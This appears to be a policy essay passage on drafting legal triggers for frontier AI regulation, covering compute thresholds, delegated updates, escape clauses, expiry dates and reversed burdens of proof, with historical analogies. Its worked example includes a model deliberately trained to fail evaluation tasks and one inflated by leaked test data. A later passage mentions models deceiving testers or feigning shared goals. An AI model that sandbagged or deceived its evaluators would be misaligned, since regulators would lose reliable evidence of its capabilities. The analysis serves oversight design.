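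The commission's rules define exceptional circumstances as events or observations outside the range for which scientists tested the formula, so that following its catch limit could be highly risky or inappropriate. Scientists look for them every year. A survey result far from anything in the simulations or catches well above the limit could qualify. If the scientists find any, they judge how serious the problem is and recommend a response, such as collecting more data, changing the catch limit or reviewing the formula.

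The commission had good reason to want such a clause. It had chosen an earlier formula in 2005, but the next year reviewers found evidence of large unreported catches over many years. Scientists had tested that formula on badly wrong figures, and the commission never used it. Possible unreported catches came up again in the 2010s, but by then scientists could examine the problem in the annual review while the commission kept using the formula to set limits. By 2020 the stock had recovered to an estimated 20% of its unfished level. Lower catches probably explain most of the recovery, but the commission did keep a formula in use through several surprises.

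This method suits scenario misspecification, because people can often see that an assumption has failed before any harm occurs. Governments could have written into their 2009 pandemic plans the assumption that the virus would kill at least, say, one patient in 200. They would then have had to review the plans once the new virus was clearly much milder, although the worrying early figures from Mexico would have delayed this.

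An AI trigger could likewise state the conditions under which its test is reliable, such as a maximum number of tokens for each task, or one model working alone. If developers began running models in large teams, the regulator would have to review the trigger within a month. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that each finding in an outside audit of an AI company should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

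Testing is the main difficulty, because nobody has a model of AI development as good as a fish population model. The tested range would rest on a few past AI systems and a lot of judgement. False alarms are also likely. If a regulator watches 20 independent indicators, and each has a 5% chance of leaving its expected range in a normal year, at least one will leave its range in about 64% of normal years (1 − 0.95²⁰). Without the separate judgement about severity, these alarms would suspend the rule in most normal years.

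### Letting an agency update the number

A legislature can also let someone else change the threshold, which is the most direct remedy for a proxy that drifts. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and warn that legislators tend to leave it out unless someone pushes for it. The final text of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, adjusted its thresholds for inflation but provided no other way to update them.

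Existing laws and proposals differ in how much they delegate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) points out that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold and add benchmarks without a vote of the full Parliament. An amendment takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. California's SB 53 delegates much less. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

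The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill whose sponsors released a discussion draft in December 2026, would delegate far more. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require developers to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

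Such bounds would be hard to enforce if they depended only on measured capability. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, was too imprecise to prove a breach of a twofold limit. Breaches of a limit on inputs are easier to prove, but the limit goes out of date. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two. Companies would have to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish. Auditors would check those shares, and the government would measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast.

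Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using tests in a similar way to adjust a compute threshold. If a new model matched an older model's results with half the compute, the regulator could halve the threshold. This keeps the threshold verifiable and corrects some of the drift. But the regulator has to know how much compute both models used, and a developer could tune a model to the tests.

The other weakness is delay, because the compute needed for a given capability can fall before the rules take effect. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations when the bill passes would take about 7 × 10²⁴ after 18 months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarized by the Office of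 Rep. Trahan (2026), set 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, and at the same rate the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 2.4 in that time.

Legislators worry that an agency will use its power to regulate things they never had in mind. Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause, which might limit updates to the most advanced models in a field or to those that substantially raise a named risk. They also recommend a fixed schedule for reviews, a named and properly funded agency, and the power to act between reviews when necessary. A purpose clause might also help in court. The Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs because Congress had not clearly authorized them.

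ARI's blueprint restricts updates differently, by never letting them lower safety standards. This makes sense for safeguards, which a company might lobby to weaken. The same rule would be a mistake for defining who is covered, because training gets cheaper and a fixed threshold may come to include many harmless models. Arnold and Bernardo expect errors in both directions, so an agency needs the power to remove models from a law's coverage as well as add them.

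### Definitions that move with the best models

Some definitions update automatically because they compare each model with the current best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Brundage and colleagues similarly count models, and the systems built around them, that are no more than a year behind the state of the art.

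Suppose the best model that has been in wide use for a year scores 140 on some index, and three newer models score 145, 152 and 158. The Forum's definition covers all three. If progress then stalls for a year, the score to beat becomes 158. A new model that scores 157 is not covered, although it is more capable than two of the models covered a year earlier. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition would cover very few systems in a slowdown.

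A relative definition can therefore stop matching the danger, as can the moving compute threshold that Kumar and Manning considered. One remedy is to keep a model covered until its developer obtains an exemption. Arnold and Bernardo describe exemptions for models that have added nothing to a particular risk after months of use.

General tests can also miss specialized models. A model trained on biological data, for example, could be dangerous but score poorly on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any one of which would be enough to trigger action. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, which Mowshowitz examined in *RTFB*, took this approach. Its "high-concern" tier included models "at or very near the frontier" and also any model with a capability that could pose major security risks. Joining conditions with "or" catches more dangerous models but also flags more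 harmless ones, while joining them with "and" does the reverse. If each of two independent tests catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, joining them with "or" catches 96% and wrongly flags 36%.

Lifland and colleagues would use a model's age instead of its score. Companies could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The feedback loop from one generation to the next could then repeat at most four times in three years. A date is much easier to check than a capability, but developers now keep training their models after the first run, so the rule would have to define when training is finished.

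### Acting unless danger is ruled out

Most triggers require someone to show that the danger is present. Drafters can reverse the burden, so that the precaution applies until someone shows that the danger is absent. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it applied stronger safeguards to a model because it could not rule out dangerous capabilities. Reversing the burden reduces missed triggers when tests are weak and gives the developer, who usually has the best evidence, a reason to produce it.

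Two proposals in Congress would reverse the burden by law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*).

A well-written trigger can still fail if the evaluation it depends on is late. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. If companies release 20 models a year and CAISI has the staff to evaluate 12, eight go out without a finished evaluation. If developers had to wait instead, the queue would grow by eight models a year, many of them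 harmless. More staff would fix both problems, but where staff are short, drafters have to choose between letting models out before their evaluations are finished and delaying harmless ones.

American drug law once had the weaker version. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, repeatedly judged it incomplete, and each new submission restarted the clock. She was still asking for evidence when doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. The deadline did no harm because one official was persistent. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the agency's approval before selling a new drug.

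A trigger that reverses the burden of proof also needs to state how much proof is enough, because nobody can rule out a danger completely. As AI models improve, it gets harder even to make a reasonable case that they lack a capability. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) gives an example from METR, where Painter is policy director. METR had spent months designing research tasks that would take an expert eight hours, and AI models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter suggests that some triggers might have to rely on other evidence, such as incident reports or how much a company uses AI in its own research.

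If no advanced model can be shown to lack the capability, the precaution applies permanently. It is then more useful to test whether the safeguards work, and Lifland and colleagues prefer a long-term rule based on that. Outside assessors would examine each company's case for safety, and the government would set a maximum risk, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month (a steady 1% a month adds up to more than 11% a year). They admit that such assessments are subjective, which makes the rule easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

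### Expiry dates and forced reviews

An expiry date protects against a trigger that nobody gets round to correcting, because the rule ends if nobody acts. The record suggests that an expiry date forces a decision but doesn't ensure a careful one. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Congress renewed the other two several times, along with a related power from 2004, but all three lapsed in March 2020 when Congress and the president failed to agree on another renewal.

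Different parts of a trigger should expire at different times. ARI's blueprint would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That may be reasonable for an agency and its powers, but it would be far too long for a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about ten million in nine years.

Drafters can work out the review interval from how much drift they will accept. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of d in

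t = ln d ÷ ln 6 years.

To keep the drift below a factor of two, they need a review about every 4.6 months, and to keep it below three, about every 7.4 months. California's annual review allows drift by a factor of six, even if the legislature adopts each recommendation at once. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews both on a schedule and after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, which helps when progress is faster than expected.

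The text also has to specify what happens after a trigger expires. If a numerical trigger expires and nothing replaces it, a legislative dispute over renewal can leave an agency powerless during an emergency. A safer design lets the numerical trigger expire first and keeps the weaker catch-all power in force for another year. The agency then has some authority during the dispute, but not enough to make renewal unnecessary.

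### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets someone set a commitment aside when keeping it would do more harm than breaking it. It protects against false triggers and against responses that no longer make sense, but it can also leave the commitment with no force. The political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled this problem in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government hands control of interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can still overrule the banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so.

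If the government can overrule the central banker without penalty, it does so whenever it is tempted, and nobody believes the promise of low inflation. If overruling is impossible, the banker may respond far too little to an extreme shock. The best penalty is somewhere between these extremes. In the model, the government never has to overrule the banker, because in an extreme situation the banker gives way just enough that overruling isn't worth the penalty.

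In a simpler, invented version, a government gains 3 by breaking its promise in an ordinary year and would lose 60 by keeping it in a rare emergency. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 2, the government breaks it every year. If the penalty is 80, the government keeps the promise even in the emergency. With any penalty between 3 and 60, it breaks the promise only in the emergency, as it should. The government loses less in an emergency if the penalty is near the low end of that range, but this leaves little room for error if the drafters have underestimated the gain from breaking the promise in an ordinary year.

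Nineteenth-century Britain had an informal escape of this kind. An 1844 act limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. During financial panics in 1847, 1857 and 1866, ministers told the Bank it could exceed the limit and said they would ask Parliament to protect it from the legal consequences. In return, the Bank had to charge borrowers a high interest rate, at least 8% in 1847 and 10% in the two later panics. This discouraged anyone who did not urgently need the money. The permission alone calmed people in 1847 and 1866, so the Bank exceeded the limit only in 1857.

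Painter describes an escape clause in METR's original proposal for AI developers' scaling policies. A developer could continue past its own red line if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerably high, for instance because dangerous models were widely available abroad, and that stopping would make matters worse. It would then have to notify the authorities, argue for government intervention, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was now real. It might also demonstrate the dangerous capability to officials.

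Much of this was undefined when Painter spoke in 2025. He asked what would count as arguing for intervention, and whether a company using the clause should have to disclose more than usual. He thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their red lines because others were doing so. Two rivals could each use the clause by pointing to the other's model as proof that the risk was already high.

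The duties Painter lists are what Lohmann would call the cost of escape, and they may be too light to deter a developer. If a delay would cost a developer $5 billion and the embarrassment of a public warning would cost $500 million, the clause won't hold the developer back. It would help to require a large deposit that the developer gets back only if an independent panel later agrees that the escape was justified. Painter mainly hopes, though, that if several companies say openly that they can no longer manage the risk and are continuing only because of competition, governments will have a problem they know how to solve. It is better for an escape clause to force this admission than for a company to quietly pretend it has met its commitments.

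### Testing a draft on past and invented events

Drafters can find many of these faults before a trigger takes effect by checking which events on a list would have met it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, much as they do for nuclear facilities, and test the levels against real incidents.

A trigger that catches ten out of ten past events could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The evidence is even weaker if the drafters used the same ten events to choose the conditions, so they should set some events aside while writing and use them only for the test.

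Drafters can get more test cases from a short history by changing one detail of each event at a time. Imagining that all the deaths in the 2014 Ebola epidemic had occurred in one country would have exposed the border condition that later blocked payment for North Kivu. Imagining a dangerous AI model trained with a tenth of the compute would expose the weakness of a fixed compute threshold. People who write entirely invented events should not see the draft, because they may unconsciously write events that fit it. A separate group should see the draft and try to get around it.

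Some advocates of pausing AI development use this kind of test to argue for acting now. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", which would hold developers to the conditions that people would have written some years ago. They argue that a sensible person in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. They say models have now done these things, or come close, so developers should pause until they have put in place the protections that safety researchers agree are needed. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a model has strictly met each condition, because developers should pause when a model looks potentially dangerous.

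These imagined commitments are open to hindsight bias, because nobody signed them and people who write them today know which events have happened. Someone who wants a pause will imagine a 2020 drafter who worried about deception, while someone who opposes one will imagine a drafter who worried only about mass casualties. Also, given what people have learned since 2020, a model that deceives a tester in a contrived experiment may be less dangerous than a drafter would have assumed then, which would make the imagined condition a false trigger.

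The objection defeats the claim that developers are bound by promises they never made, but it leaves the underlying worry that people get used to each new capability and keep moving the threshold. Commitments that people actually wrote, such as Anthropic's dropped promise to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, are better evidence of this. Drafters could ask a range of experts to write down now what they would want done if certain events happened by 2028, and publish the dated answers. Experts who later changed their minds would have to explain what they had learned.

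### One trigger written three ways

The differences are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose a legislature wants to let an agency suspend AI models that could carry out serious cyberattacks. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare number | The agency may suspend a model for 90 days if it completes at least 60 of the 100 tasks in the agency's network-attack test. |
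| Standard | The agency may suspend a model for up to 90 days if it poses a serious threat to public safety. |
| Layered | **60 or more:** suspension for 90 days, ending early if the developer proves that the danger is absent. **45 to 59:** no release until the developer shows that nothing has held the score down. **Danger of similar severity that the test does not measure:** suspension for 10 days on a written finding, renewable once. **Review:** new tasks every six months; the numbers lapse after a year unless the agency renews them, and the 10-day power a year later. |

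Four models then appear. The first is what the drafters expected. It scores 72 and can break into real networks. The second scores only 30 but poses a new danger, because it is very good at talking employees into giving up their passwords. The test misses this skill because it involves no people. The third scores 64 only because the tasks leaked into its training data, and it completes just 20 fresh ones. The fourth scores 59 because its developer trained it to fail some tasks, and a little retraining would bring it to 75.

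A dangerous model does 10 units of damage a day for 90 days unless the agency suspends it, and a needless suspension does 1 unit a day. Under the standard, the agency always reaches the right answer, but only after 20 days of argument. Under the layered text, the agency takes three days to write a finding about the novel danger, and the legislature extends the suspension before it expires. The developer of the third model takes ten days to prove that the tasks leaked.

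| Event | Bare number | Standard | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected danger | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Novel danger | 900 | 200 | 30 |
| Mild but over the line | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Deliberately just under | 900 | 200 | 0 |
| Total loss | 1,890 | 600 | 40 |

The layered text also makes honest developers wait if their models score between 45 and 59, which the four events leave out. If 20 of them each wait ten days, that adds 200, for a total of 240. The standard would match that total if the argument took eight days instead of 20, so an agency that can decide quickly and correctly needs layers less. But if the agency wrongly cleared one of the three dangerous models, the standard's total would rise to 1,300. If only the expected danger ever appeared, the bare number would be the best of the three, because it would catch that model without making anyone else wait.

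The layered text's total depends most on what happens when the short suspension ends. If the legislature does not extend it after 20 days, the novel model does damage for another 67 days and the total rises to 910, which is worse than under the standard. Letting a court extend the suspension would make that less likely, since a judge can usually hear an urgent case sooner than a legislature can pass a law.
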